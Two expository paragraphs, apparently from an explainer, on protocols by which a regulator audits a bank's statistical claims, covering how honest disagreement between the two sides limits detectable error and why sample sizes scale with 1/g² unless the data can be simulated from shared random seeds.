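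Two honest people can also disagree about whether a letter is clear. If the regulator and the bank disagree on 3% of letters, 700 checks will produce about 21 conflicts even if the bank is completely honest, so the auditor can't reject the claim at the first conflict. Couteau and colleagues give a protocol that works as long as g is larger than 2κ, where κ now stands for the average disagreement between the two sides. With 3% disagreement, the regulator can therefore rely on detecting an error in the bank's claim only if it exceeds 6 percentage points. Clearer instructions for judging the letters could reduce the disagreement, which could improve this audit more than better cryptography would.

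Couteau and colleagues prove that, even with the provider's help, the auditor needs a random sample of fresh records whose size is proportional to 1/g², unless the true average is close to 0 or 1. This holds however many messages the two sides exchange. She can use a smaller sample only if a computer program generates the data. Both sides can then run the program with the same random seeds, perhaps taken from a lottery draw, and the auditor has to generate only about 1/g records herself. The result would apply to simulated applicants, who may borrow, earn and default quite differently from the bank's real customers.
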